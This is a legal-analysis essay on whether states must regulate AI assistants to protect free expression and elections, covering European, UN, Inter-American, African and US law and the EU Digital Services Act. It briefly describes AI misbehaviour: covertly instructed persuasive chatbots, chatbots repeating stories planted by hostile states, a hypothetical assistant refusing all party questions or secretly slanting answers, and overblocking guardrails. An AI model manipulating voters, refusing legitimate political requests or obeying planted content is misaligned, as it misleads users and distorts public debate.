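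One argument for judicial restraint is that the judges' knowledge is limited. They supervise 46 countries with different threats and electoral systems, and have no good way to test whether a delay on social media posts would help. The British government argued that a state that must respect political speech should have only a limited role in refereeing public debate. John-Hopkins adds that governments can exaggerate or invent foreign interference to discredit opponents. A demanding duty to defend elections would give such a government a better excuse for doing so.

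These arguments are strong against ordering a state to remove or label particular speech, but much weaker against requiring it to investigate what happened. The Intelligence and Security Committee had asked for an assessment of interference in the referendum, with a public summary. A duty to produce one after credible allegations of interference in a parliamentary election would not silence anybody, and it would give future applicants some of the evidence the Court demands. A government could still write the assessment to suit itself, so an independent body would have to do it.

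### Influence without a hostile state

The duty in *Bradshaw* concerns interference by a hostile state. As De Naeyer notes, the judgment does not settle what happens when the disinformation comes from domestic politicians or the government itself. A state can still have a duty when the source is domestic, because the Russian television case concerned the country's own media. But restricting domestic politicians would limit their strong rights to political speech, which cover some exaggeration, while taking down a network of fake accounts silences few genuine speakers.

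The Court's reasoning is harder to apply to commercial influence. The judgment quotes a Council of Europe report about young people in the Macedonian town of Veles who ran sensational websites for American readers during the 2016 election. They seem to have wanted advertising money and not cared who won. If the duty exists to protect voters, the website owners' motive should matter little. But the Court's reasoning draws on the idea of a democracy defending itself against people who want to destroy it, and people who want advertising money hardly fit that description.

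The judgment quotes the British government's distinction between disinformation, spread deliberately, and misinformation, spread inadvertently. Nearly all the reasoning concerns disinformation, although the judges remark that either kind could interfere with the right to receive information. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong registration deadline, as some have done in tests, would normally be spreading misinformation. According to Pentney and Shattock, the Russian television case required coverage by state-controlled media to be compatible with free elections even without direct proof of deliberate manipulation. That gives some support to a duty based on effects rather than intent, but private companies' errors are very different from coverage by state-controlled television. Scattered wrong answers would also be unlikely to impair the essence of a whole electorate's choice.

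Jakab's example of infected chatbots combines intended and unintended influence. A hostile state plants false stories where a chatbot will find them, and the chatbot repeats them to voters without the company intending it. Because the interference begins with a hostile state, it could fall within the *Bradshaw* test even though the company made an innocent mistake.

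## Is the duty recognised outside Europe?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are American companies. The European Convention does not bind the United States, but the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a United Nations treaty that more than 170 states have joined, does. China, the other main home of AI developers, signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

Article 2 of the Covenant requires each state "to respect and to ensure" the rights that follow, which creates both negative and positive obligations. Each state must also pass the laws those rights require and provide a remedy for violations. Article 19 protects the right "to hold opinions without interference" and the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". It omits the phrase "by public authority", which appears in the European Convention on Human Rights, so someone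 complaining about a private company does not have to explain why those words don't rule out the complaint. A state may never restrict the holding of opinions, but it may restrict expression by law where this is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals.

### How the UN's experts read the Covenant

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its General Comment 31 (2004) says that the Covenant does not directly bind private parties, but that states must also protect people from "acts committed by private persons or entities" (paragraph reproduced in the Carter Center's database of election standards). A state can violate the Covenant by failing to exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress the harm they cause.

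The UN Human Rights Committee repeated this for opinion and expression in paragraph 7 of General Comment 34 (2011). In both comments, it said the duty applies only as far as the rights are "amenable to application between private persons or entities". The right to a fair criminal trial clearly is not, but freedom of expression can be, because a gang can silence a journalist. The Committee has not explained which private refusals to publish or answer the duty covers, and the Strasbourg court left the same gap in *Appleby*.

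Under paragraph 40 of General Comment 34, states should promote a plurality of media and take appropriate action against "undue media dominance or concentration" by private groups, where a monopoly could reduce the diversity of sources and views. A regulator could therefore act before anyone proves that a particular speaker has lost an audience. However, the paragraph was written for newspapers and broadcasters, and it gives no threshold for dominance.

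UN committees publish their interpretations of treaties in general comments, as FIDH's *General comments* explains. These comments do not bind states, which neither negotiate nor ratify them. Still, the International Court of Justice held in the *Diallo* case (2010) that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations. The Committee also decides individual complaints, but only against states that have accepted a separate protocol. Austria has accepted it, but Britain and the United States have not. The student in Vienna could therefore, in principle, complain to the Committee once the Austrian courts had turned her down.

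### What the special rapporteurs have said about AI

Both general comments predate AI assistants. The special rapporteurs on freedom of expression, who are independent experts with mandates from international bodies, have applied the Covenant to AI assistants most directly. In October 2025 Irene Khan, then the UN's rapporteur, and her counterparts at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission issued a *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*.

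The four experts wrote that states with jurisdiction over AI companies "have a responsibility to introduce and enforce regulations" that reduce the harm these companies do to human rights. They said that, at a minimum, states should make companies examine the risks to free expression at every stage of a system's life, under outside scrutiny, and correct the problems they find. They also said companies should have to be transparent enough for others to identify bias and establish who is liable. The experts want states to have generative AI tested, publish the detailed findings and act against concentrated market power.

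Almost all of this concerns procedure and competition. The experts do not ask governments to prescribe an assistant's answers, and they warn that responses to AI must not suppress political commentary or satire.

The declaration makes a stronger claim about opinion. The experts argue that AI intrudes on an absolute right when it manipulates people without their consent, citing personalised persuasion as an example. If they are right, a state could not excuse the manipulation by weighing it against other interests. But every election campaign tries to change minds, so a regulator would first have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Asking whether people consented helps in the clearest cases. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed to argue against its users would probably count as manipulative, and the openly persuasive one would not, even though it changed opinions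 far more.

The same four offices issued another *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026) in May, this time about children. It covers companies that develop generative AI. States "must prohibit" AI tools from making sexualised images of children, while companies "should make a reasonable effort" to let children reach a diversity of views. The experts evidently regard preventing a grave harm as a firm duty and securing pluralism inside a product as something looser.

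Khan's last report to the Human Rights Council, the UN body of 47 governments that appoints the rapporteur, is dated 11 June 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, she was concerned about AI services that both generate content and control the platform that delivers it. She argued that international human rights law has no gaps and that governments lack only the political will to apply it.

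Khan's description of the law is too optimistic. The general principle exists, but no UN body has said when a private assistant's answer, or its refusal to answer, puts a state in breach of Article 19. Her warning about leaving the matter to governments is better supported. At a press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, she called for "smart regulation" by regulators free of political influence, and said that states very often use their authority to censor speech. Britain responded in the *UK statement for the interactive dialogue on freedom of expression* (2026) by asking her how states could avoid over-regulation.

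The UN's human rights office has reached a similar view about regulation. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, which summarises the office's report, states must regulate private actors throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. Neither the rapporteurs nor the office can make a binding ruling, but a court could cite their work as evidence of how the law is developing.

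### What companies owe, and to whom

Much of this work relies on the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, drafted for the UN and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states have a **duty to protect** people from abuse by businesses, through effective policies, laws, regulation and courts. Companies have a **responsibility to respect** human rights by avoiding infringing them and dealing with the harm they are involved in. Both should help provide a remedy for people whose rights a business has infringed.

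To meet the responsibility to respect, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing how its activities could affect people's rights, acting on the findings, checking whether its response worked and telling the public what it did. For the student's pamphlet, the developer would test whether its assistant refuses requests to criticise some governments more often than others, look for the cause, and publish the result along with any changes.

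If the developer does none of this, it has not broken a treaty. States' duty to protect comes from treaties they have ratified, such as the Covenant, which companies cannot ratify. The Guiding Principles describe that duty and expressly create no new obligations in international law. Companies' responsibility to respect rights is a standard of expected conduct, to which investors, customers and journalists can hold them. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote in a comment on a related treaty that businesses are expected to respect rights whether or not domestic law requires it.

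Ruggie chose this approach after a more ambitious one had failed. In 2003 a group of UN experts approved draft norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies, but governments declined to adopt them the following year. In 2014 the Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate a binding treaty on business. Meanwhile, a state can turn the responsibility into domestic law, as France did in 2017 when it required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious abuses.

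### Private controls in the Americas

The *American Convention on Human Rights* (1969) is more explicit than the European Convention or the Covenant. Article 13(3) forbids restricting expression by indirect means, such as "the abuse of government or private controls" over newsprint, broadcasting frequencies or equipment for spreading information. It also forbids restricting expression by "any other means tending to impede the communication and circulation of ideas".

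The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted the clause in Advisory Opinion OC-5/85. Costa Rican courts had convicted Stephen Schmidt, an American, of working as a journalist without belonging to the national association of journalists. The government then asked the Court whether compulsory membership was compatible with the Convention. The Court said it was not, insofar as it kept people from using the media to express themselves or pass on information.

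The judges reasoned that freedom of expression belongs both to the individual who speaks and to society, which is entitled to receive what others have to say. Nobody may therefore use the right to spread information to justify a monopoly, public or private, that shapes opinion from a single point of view. The judges then read Article 13(3) together with the states' promise in Article 1 to ensure everyone's rights, and concluded that a state can break the Convention by restricting expression directly or by failing to prevent private controls from restricting it.

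This is the clearest statement of the duty in any regional system, but it was an advisory opinion about a professional association, so the judges did not have to decide how much private control is too much. When the Court applied Article 13(3) in *Granier and Others v. Venezuela* (2015), the case concerned government controls. Radio Caracas Televisión had broadcast since 1953 and was critical of President Hugo Chávez. He announced in December 2006 that it would not get a new licence. It went off the air the following May, and a state channel took over its frequency.

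Venezuela said it wanted to democratise the airwaves and make their content more plural. The judges accepted that a state could pursue this aim and that no broadcaster has a right to automatic licence renewal, but they found that the government's real purpose was to silence a critic. They ordered the government to restore the licence until it held an open and independent competition for the frequency. Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the judgment unenforceable. A government like this one can use a duty to secure pluralism as a respectable reason to take a critical company off the air, and judges may detect the real reason only years later.

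The Inter-American Court of Human Rights enforced a positive duty in *Maya Kaqchikel Indigenous Peoples of Sumpango v. Guatemala* (2021). Guatemala awarded radio frequencies to the highest bidder, which in practice shut out poor indigenous communities, and the authorities raided stations that broadcast without a licence. The judges ordered the state to reserve part of the spectrum for indigenous community radio. As in *Centro Europa 7*, the dispute was about access to something the state allocated, whereas no government allocates the right to run an AI assistant in that way.

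### The African Commission's declaration

Article 9 of the *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* (1981) gives every individual the right to receive information and to express opinions "within the law", but does not mention private power. The African Commission, which monitors the Charter, addressed private power in *SERAC v. Nigeria* (2001), where it found that Nigeria had failed to protect the Ogoni people from damage done by oil companies. It cited, among other authorities, the Strasbourg judgment in *X and Y v. the Netherlands*.

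The Commission applied the idea to speech in its *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa* (2019). States must protect people against private parties whose acts or omissions curtail these freedoms. "Omissions" could include an assistant leaving something out. States must also take positive measures to promote diverse media. The Declaration goes further than the older treaties by naming AI. Under Principle 39, states must ensure that internet intermediaries' use of AI and algorithms is compatible with human rights law and does not infringe freedom of expression or access to information.

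The Commission seems to have had search engines and social networks in mind, since they carry other people's content and the principle also deals with content moderation. A lawyer could dispute whether a company whose model writes its own answers is an intermediary. The declaration is not a treaty, but the Commission uses it to interpret Article 9, which binds the states that have ratified the Charter.

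### Why American law is different

Wisconsin social workers received repeated reports in the early 1980s that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. They took the boy into custody for three days, returned him to his father, and noted his injuries on later visits to the home. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, who was four, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the county had not violated Joshua DeShaney's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his father's abuse. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The majority held that this limits what a state may do to people but does not require it to protect them from one another. A duty could arise if the state had locked someone up,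 leaving him unable to look after himself. Otherwise, the voters of Wisconsin could create a duty through ordinary legislation. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the county had taken over the job of protecting children, so neighbours and doctors who reported their fears had relied on it to act.

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and judges read it as a restriction on government. In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not oblige broadcasters to sell airtime for political messages. Even *Marsh v. Alabama*, the company-town case that the Strasbourg judges cited in *Appleby*, did not create a duty to protect. Alabama had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of trespass for handing out literature on a company's pavement, and the Supreme Court stopped the state from punishing her. The Constitution therefore does not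 require American legislatures to regulate AI assistants, though they may choose to, subject to any First Amendment protection for what the models write.

The Covenant did not change this, because when the United States ratified it in 1992, it declared that Articles 1 to 27 are "not self-executing", meaning that people cannot rely on them in American courts unless Congress passes a law to give them effect. The Supreme Court relied on that declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). The United States also declared that countries should restrict rights as little as possible, even where the Covenant permits restrictions. The United States still has the duty in international law, but Americans have nowhere to enforce it, since they cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee either.

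Jessica Lenahan's case shows how US constitutional law and the Inter-American human rights system differ on the duty to protect. In 1999 her estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of a restraining order, and the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, did not act on her repeated calls. The girls were found dead that night. She lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Six years later the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the United States had failed in its duty to protect her and the girls, under a 1948 declaration that the American government regards as non-binding. The United States signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977 but has never ratified it. If American law recognises no constitutional duty in a case like hers, a claim that the state failed to regulate an unhelpful chatbot has no prospect of success there.

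### A treaty written for AI

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is open to countries outside Europe. Its parties would have to keep AI consistent with human rights and, under Article 5, seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) lists the treaty's other principles, including transparency, oversight and accountability for harm.

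The treaty is weaker on private developers than on public authorities. Under Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, each party "shall apply" the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally.

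The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records how some signatories have chosen to deal with private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, so the treaty may add little to existing law for companies there. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures without specifying any. A country could use that option to rely on voluntary commitments from companies, though it would have to defend them as serving the treaty's purpose. Parties report to one another on what they have done, and individuals cannot take a complaint under the treaty to any court.

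The treaty was not yet in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Twenty-one parties had signed, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified, in May 2026. The Union is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

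## Do these duties extend to AI assistants?

The Council of Europe's guidance note on generative AI and freedom of expression gives the most direct official answer so far. It states that governments have a positive obligation to create good conditions for free expression, including when people use generative AI to express themselves or find information. The note infers this obligation from older judgments because, as it acknowledges, the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on a case about generative AI.

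The inference goes slightly further than the judgments. In *Özgür Gündem*, the judges wrote that effective freedom of expression "may require" protective measures, even between private parties. The drafters repeated that sentence almost word for word but changed "may require" to "requires". A court hearing a case about an AI assistant would still have to ask whether the duty exists in that context.

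The note is not binding. The Council of Europe's media committee went through the draft section by section and adopted it in December 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *28th Plenary meeting* (2026), members proposed amendments partly to avoid "overly prescriptive language" and to allow for different national approaches. The Ministers' Deputies, who represent the governments, "took note" of the adopted text on 8 April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026) records that they adopted a Recommendation on online safety the same day. Recommendations are not binding either, but governments adopt them as their own position, which they do not do when they take note of a document. A lawyer could therefore cite the note as an expert reading of Article 10, but not as proof that 46 governments accept that reading.

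A more authoritative text may follow. The Council of Europe's *29th Plenary meeting* (2026) reports that a group of experts is preparing a Recommendation on media pluralism online, due by the end of 2027. The group plans to cover the roles and risks of generative AI tools.

### Guardrails as a threat to expression

Developers use guardrails, meaning filters and training that stop an assistant from producing certain content, to prevent harm. The Council of Europe's drafters accepted that guardrails have clear benefits, but warned that badly designed ones can become undue influence, manipulation or even censorship. They thought the danger was greatest where moderation is automatic, lacks human oversight, and ignores language, culture or satire. They also warned that too little moderation can harm expression, for example by letting hate speech spread.

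The drafters would hold guardrails to the usual legal test, which requires any restriction to have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. But that test binds only states, so a developer does not breach the Convention by blocking harmless satire.

The note groups what governments should do under four verbs:

- **Observe.** States should set up independent bodies that test AI systems continuously for their effects on expression, and publish the findings.
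- **Assess.** States should require impact assessments that cover freedom of expression, with specific ones during election periods. Someone should also assess each planned safeguard before it takes effect, in case it restricts too much.
- **Enable.** States should support independent journalism, and consider making developers let users take their data to a competitor. They should also consider supporting public alternatives to commercial services.
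- **Empower.** States should teach people how generative AI works and improve remedies for anyone whose expression it unduly restricts.

Hardly any of this specifies what an assistant's answers must contain. The harshest measure, which the drafters suggest as a possible remedy, is to let regulators suspend a product from the market until its maker corrects the problem.

### An assistant that won't discuss any party

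To see how far the existing case law would go, suppose a European country is electing its parliament and has no law on AI assistants in election campaigns. A quarter of its voters use Beacon, an assistant made by a Californian company. That is a larger share than now use all chatbots combined for news, so the example favours a duty to act.

Beacon declines every question about a political party and links to the electoral commission. Voters have lost a convenient source, but they can still read manifestos, watch debates and search the web, so their complaint would fail the essence test from *Appleby*. Article 10 also protects access only to information that others are willing to give, and Beacon's developer is unwilling. The refusals barely reduce pluralism, because they favour no party and other media still cover all of them. A Council of Europe factsheet explains that the right to free elections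 does not guarantee a party airtime on radio or television, and the right is unlikely to guarantee a place in a chatbot's answers either.

The complaint would be much stronger if the state had caused the refusals. If Beacon refused because its developer feared a new law imposing heavy fines for any mistake about a candidate, the government would have to justify that law, as Switzerland had to justify its ban on political advertising in *VgT*. It would also matter if the electoral commission had closed its own voter guide and sent people to Beacon instead, because the state would have made a private assistant part of its system for informing voters.

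### An assistant that won't discuss one party

Now suppose Beacon answers questions about every party except a small farmers' party. Nobody intended this. The party's name triggers a filter against violent extremism because it resembles the name of a banned group.

The party has published its programme and voters are asking about it, but Beacon will not pass it on. This resembles the case of the family in Stockholm, whose landlord interfered with their access to foreign broadcasts. But the family had no real substitute for their satellite dish, whereas a voter can open the party's website in a few seconds. The party would therefore probably lose under the case law on private interference.

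The farmers' party's best argument comes from the right to free elections. The factsheet says that an issue could arise in exceptional circumstances, for example if one party could not get airtime during an election period while others could. This example is hypothetical and concerns broadcasting, but it describes the party's complaint quite well.

The duty might extend to AI assistants even if no one intends them to skew public debate. In *Communist Party of Russia*, the judges asked whether a state had to ensure balanced election coverage even without direct proof of deliberate manipulation. But the question concerned state-controlled media, and according to the passage in the Carter Center's database, a state need take only the measures "reasonably available" to it.

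The response to the party's complaint would therefore matter a great deal. If the developer fixed the filter in two days, the party would have little left to argue about. If the party alerted the authorities a month before polling day, and no official had the power even to ask the developer for an explanation, the party could argue that the state knew of the problem and had a simple remedy available. Turkey lost *Özgür Gündem* largely because its authorities knew of a threat and did almost nothing, although the threat in that case was the much more serious one of murder.

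The number of assistants affected would matter too. If several developers had bought the same filter, switching to another assistant would not help, and the complaint would concern pluralism across the whole market. If the vote were for a president, the party usually could not rely on the right to free elections, because that right concerns the choice of a legislature.

### An owner who takes sides

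In the last version, Beacon's owner adds a hidden instruction that makes the assistant describe the farmers' party as corrupt and incompetent whenever a user mentions it.

This version is the most objectionable, but it isn't clearly the easiest to win. Newspaper owners may campaign against a party, and the Court expects politicians to put up with harsh criticism. In *Gaši*, the Serbian journalists lost partly because they could have sued or asked for a right of reply. If the farmers' party can get a quick court order against false statements by Beacon, the state has probably done enough. The party would have a better case if national courts held nobody legally responsible for a sentence generated by a model, because it would then have no remedy.

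The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in a Russian election case, *The Communist Party of Russia and Others v. Russia*. By the applicants' count, the Communists received about 331 minutes of negative television coverage and 82 minutes of positive coverage, with nearly all the positive coverage on talk shows. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the judges relied on laws that gave the opposition some access to television and required state-controlled media to be neutral.

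A government could cite that judgment to argue that very one-sided coverage is compatible with free elections. But the farmers' party could answer that Russia at least had rules, while its own country has none for assistants. It could also argue that viewers knew which channel they were watching, whereas Beacon's users don't know about the instruction.

Different facts could strengthen or weaken the party's complaint. If a hostile foreign government had paid for the instruction, the duty recognised in *Bradshaw* could apply. If ministers had asked for it, the state would be responsible for its own interference. If the owner also controlled the main television channels, the case would come closer to the danger described in *Centro Europa 7* of a powerful economic group dominating the media. But if Beacon's home page announced that it supported a rival party, the complaint would be weaker,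 because users could allow for the bias as newspaper readers do.

The pluralism cases might also allow a state to punish Beacon for being one-sided, as Moldova punished NIT, but that would not show that states have a duty to do so.

### Gatekeepers and alternatives

The main argument for extending the duties is that a few companies increasingly control people's access to information. Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as media technology*, point out that the Court has only once required a state to protect access to a communication technology against a private party, in the satellite dish case. They see no reason to exclude digital technologies from the principle, and think the private sector's growing control over access strengthens the argument for including them.

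Their article is mostly about newsrooms that use large language models. The satellite case fits some complaints about AI better than others. The family had lost the use of a technology, and a journalist whose account a developer closed without explanation would be in a similar position. A user who gets a poor or partial answer can still use the technology, and her complaint is about what the developer makes it produce.

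The Council of Europe's drafters found high concentration among companies that build the underlying models, because these need enormous amounts of data, talent and computing power. They found less among companies that adapt models to particular tasks, although those companies depend on the model builders. This affects how a court should count the alternatives available to users, since five apps built on one company's model may offer little more variety than one app.

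The drafters also worried about lock-in. An assistant that remembers months of conversations is more useful than a new one, and users cannot easily take that history with them. This makes switching assistants harder than opening another browser tab, at least for people who use an assistant's memory heavily.

One reply is that people still have many other sources, and anyone can download open models and run them on their own computer. Bouché and colleagues accept that the dominance of a few companies could reduce pluralism but does not have to. They add that the Court judges pluralism across the whole media system, so one assistant's slant counts for less if the rest is diverse.

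Someone arguing for a duty could answer that the Court has refused to treat older media as a complete substitute for newer ones. Bouché and colleagues cite *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), on Turkey's blocking of YouTube, for the principle that a state cannot justify blocking an online platform just because people can use older technologies. But in that case the state had imposed the block and had to justify it. When a private owner imposes the restriction, *Appleby* makes the remaining alternatives much more important. The reply about alternatives is therefore a good one at present, but it would weaken if people came to rely on assistants and stopped visiting the sources behind them.

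### Has anyone been silenced?

Most of the Court's cases on private power involved someone trying to say something, such as the campaigners in Washington with their petition or VgT with its commercial. When an assistant refuses to explain a party's tax policy, it may seem that nobody has been prevented from speaking.

That objection is strongest when the answer would have come from the model's weights, because no identifiable author wrote it and the developer is only declining to supply it. The objection is weaker when an assistant searches the web, because the assistant chooses among publishers, parties and campaigners who want an audience. A newspaper that Beacon never cites is an excluded speaker, even if neither the newspaper nor the user notices. The same missing fact could therefore raise different legal issues depending on how the assistant produced its answer.

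But even an excluded speaker has no general right to have others convey its views. Bouché and colleagues cite *Saliyev v. Russia* for the rule that Article 10 does not give people unfettered access to the media to put forward their opinions. The farmers' party could not demand a place in Beacon's answers any more than it could demand a newspaper column.

The rule that Article 10 covers only willing speakers is a serious obstacle for an individual who wants an answer, but much less of one to a duty to protect pluralism, which does not depend on anyone's right to hear from a particular company. In *Centro Europa 7*, the state owed the public a media market that newcomers could enter, and viewers did not have to show that Mediaset owed them a programme. A state could likewise have to keep the market for assistants open, or find out whether all of them omit the same subjects, even if no user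 has a right to a reply.

### Answers that nobody else sees

Television bias is fairly easy to document, as Moldova's regulator showed, because every viewer of a channel sees the same bulletins. Bias in an AI assistant like Beacon is harder to document because the assistant may give a farmer and a teacher different answers to the same question, and neither can see the other's answer.

The Council of Europe's drafters call this an "audience of one". They fear that people will receive streams of information that confirm what they already believe, and will have fewer facts in common to argue about. A more practical problem is that the usual remedy, replying in public, does not work against private conversations. This is the best reason to treat assistants differently from partisan newspapers. The farmers' party can read a hostile newspaper article and answer it, but it cannot answer a private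 conversation that it has not seen.

It also makes harm difficult to prove. The covert chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had only a tiny average effect, and nobody could identify which voters had changed their minds because of it. A government could reasonably say it has no duty to prevent an effect that researchers can barely detect.

But under *Bradshaw*, uncertainty about effects need not stop a state from acting. For assistants, the most defensible measure is to reduce that uncertainty. The guidance note identifies a considerable gap in the monitoring of undue restrictions on expression, especially in finished products. A public body could test the main assistants throughout a campaign and publish the results without restricting anyone's speech.

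Such tests, if run from new accounts, would not show what Beacon tells someone whose political views it has remembered for a year. To learn that, regulators would need conversations donated by users or access to developers' records, and either would raise privacy problems that monitoring a television channel does not.

### Which state owes the duty?

States must secure Convention rights for people within their jurisdiction, which normally means on their territory. Beacon's developer is in California, and the United States is not a party to the Convention, so the duty would fall on the country where the voters live. In the satellite case, Sweden likewise had to protect the family's access to foreign programmes because the family lived in Sweden and a Swedish court had approved their eviction.

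The developer's location abroad affects how much that state must do. The state can set conditions for offering Beacon to its residents, and it can fine a local subsidiary if there is one. It cannot send inspectors to California, and the Court does not require states to do the impossible. A state that asked for the reasons for a refusal and got no answer would be in a better position than one that never asked.

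If the developer ignored every request, the state's last resort would be to suspend or block Beacon. But this would cut off even users who had no complaint, and the state would have to justify it under Article 10. Blocking a popular assistant just before an election would also appeal to a government that disliked its answers.

Voters might prefer to complain against a different European state, such as the one where the developer has its European headquarters and regulators have more influence over it. The Court's climate cases suggest that such a complaint would fail. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people living in Portugal complained about greenhouse gas emissions from Portugal and 32 other states. The Grand Chamber rejected their complaints against the other 32 because the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction, even though each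 state could regulate polluters on its own territory.

So the state with the most control over a developer may owe a foreign voter nothing under the Convention. To address this, the guidance note proposes that national observatories share evidence and deal jointly with cross-border problems. The media committee is also preparing guidance for media regulators that will cover jurisdiction, but that too is not due until the end of 2027.

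### Who could bring a case?

Individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations can all apply to the Court, but they must first use the remedies available at home. The young people in Portugal had not done this in their complaint against Portugal itself.

The farmers' party would be the best applicant. It could record Beacon's answers about it, compare them with the answers about its rivals, and show that it had itself suffered a loss. Parties and politicians brought the Russian election case, but the European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether some of them counted as victims because it found no violation.

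A voter who asked about the party and got a refusal could also prove what had happened, but she could have found the information elsewhere in a minute or two. A voter who received a slanted answer without noticing might have suffered more harm but would have no evidence of it, so she could hardly meet the standard set in *Bradshaw*.

A digital rights group could collect evidence from many users, which would solve part of the problem. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court let an association of older women complain about climate policy but rejected the applications of four individual members. The judges based this on the special features of climate change, so a group complaining about Beacon might not be treated the same way. For national courts, the guidance note recommends that states consider collective redress for harms to society and help people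 obtain evidence of how a system restricted their expression.

### A framework or a particular answer

A state could have a duty to maintain a framework of laws and institutions that can detect serious problems with assistants and respond to them. A quite different duty would be to make sure that an assistant gives, or stops giving, a particular answer.

There is a reasonably good case that states have a duty to maintain a legal framework covering AI assistants. *Centro Europa 7* requires an effective legal and administrative framework for pluralism, and *Bradshaw* requires states to keep their protections against hostile interference under review. Although neither judgment concerned an AI company, they did not depend entirely on the technology involved. The European Court also reads the Convention in light of present-day conditions, so a state could not safely assume that its duties are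 limited to television.

That duty would be modest for now. Because states have a wide margin of appreciation and few people rely on assistants for news, a government could probably comply without passing an AI-specific law. It would need to keep track of the evidence, make sure its defamation, election and competition laws can be applied to assistants, and have an authority that can act on credible complaints during a campaign. Beacon's country might fail the last requirement if no authority could consider the farmers' party's complaint. It would not have to build a public alternative to Beacon, because human rights law has not so far required states to invest in alternative communication infrastructure, as Bouché and colleagues note.

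There is very little support for a duty to secure particular answers. Outside cases of violence, when the Court has found for applicants in disputes with private parties, a state body or a national law had usually played a direct part, as in *VgT* and the satellite case. The rules on access to newspapers and broadcasters also weigh against such a duty. The most plausible exception would arise if an assistant that many voters depend on kept excluding one lawful party during a parliamentary campaign after the authorities had learned of it. Even then, the state could meet its duty by having the exclusion removed, without deciding what Beacon should say about the party's policies.

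One weakness of a duty limited to frameworks is that a government can comply only on paper. Russian law provided for neutral coverage in 2003, but the Communists counted four times as many minutes of negative coverage as positive. The judges in *Centro Europa 7* were stricter and ruled against Italy because its ownership and licensing rules had not worked in practice.

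## What have states required of AI assistants so far?

No court has yet held that a state must regulate AI assistants, but several governments have chosen to act. Regulators in the European Union and Germany have mostly applied laws written for platforms and search engines. China wrote rules for generative AI, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's answers, and the US government set conditions for the models it buys.

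### ChatGPT as a search engine

The *Digital Services Act* (2022), an EU law on online intermediaries, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, it was the first generative AI service to come under these duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the figure of 159.1 million comes from OpenAI itself. Microsoft's Bing has 119 million users and Google Search has 364 million.

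The Act separates search engines from very large platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web to answer a question.

How a company packages its assistant affects which rules apply. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. In January 2026, the Commission used X's designation as a platform under the Digital Services Act to open an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. But a standalone assistant with 40 million European users would avoid the Act's heaviest duties,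 even if those users relied on it heavily during an election.

### What OpenAI must assess and change

Article 34 of the Act requires a designated company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Two of the listed risks bear directly on public debate:

- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information and the freedom and pluralism of the media;
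- negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", and on public security.

OpenAI has to consider its algorithms, content moderation and terms of use as possible causes. It should therefore examine whether ChatGPT refuses legitimate political requests as well as whether it spreads falsehoods.

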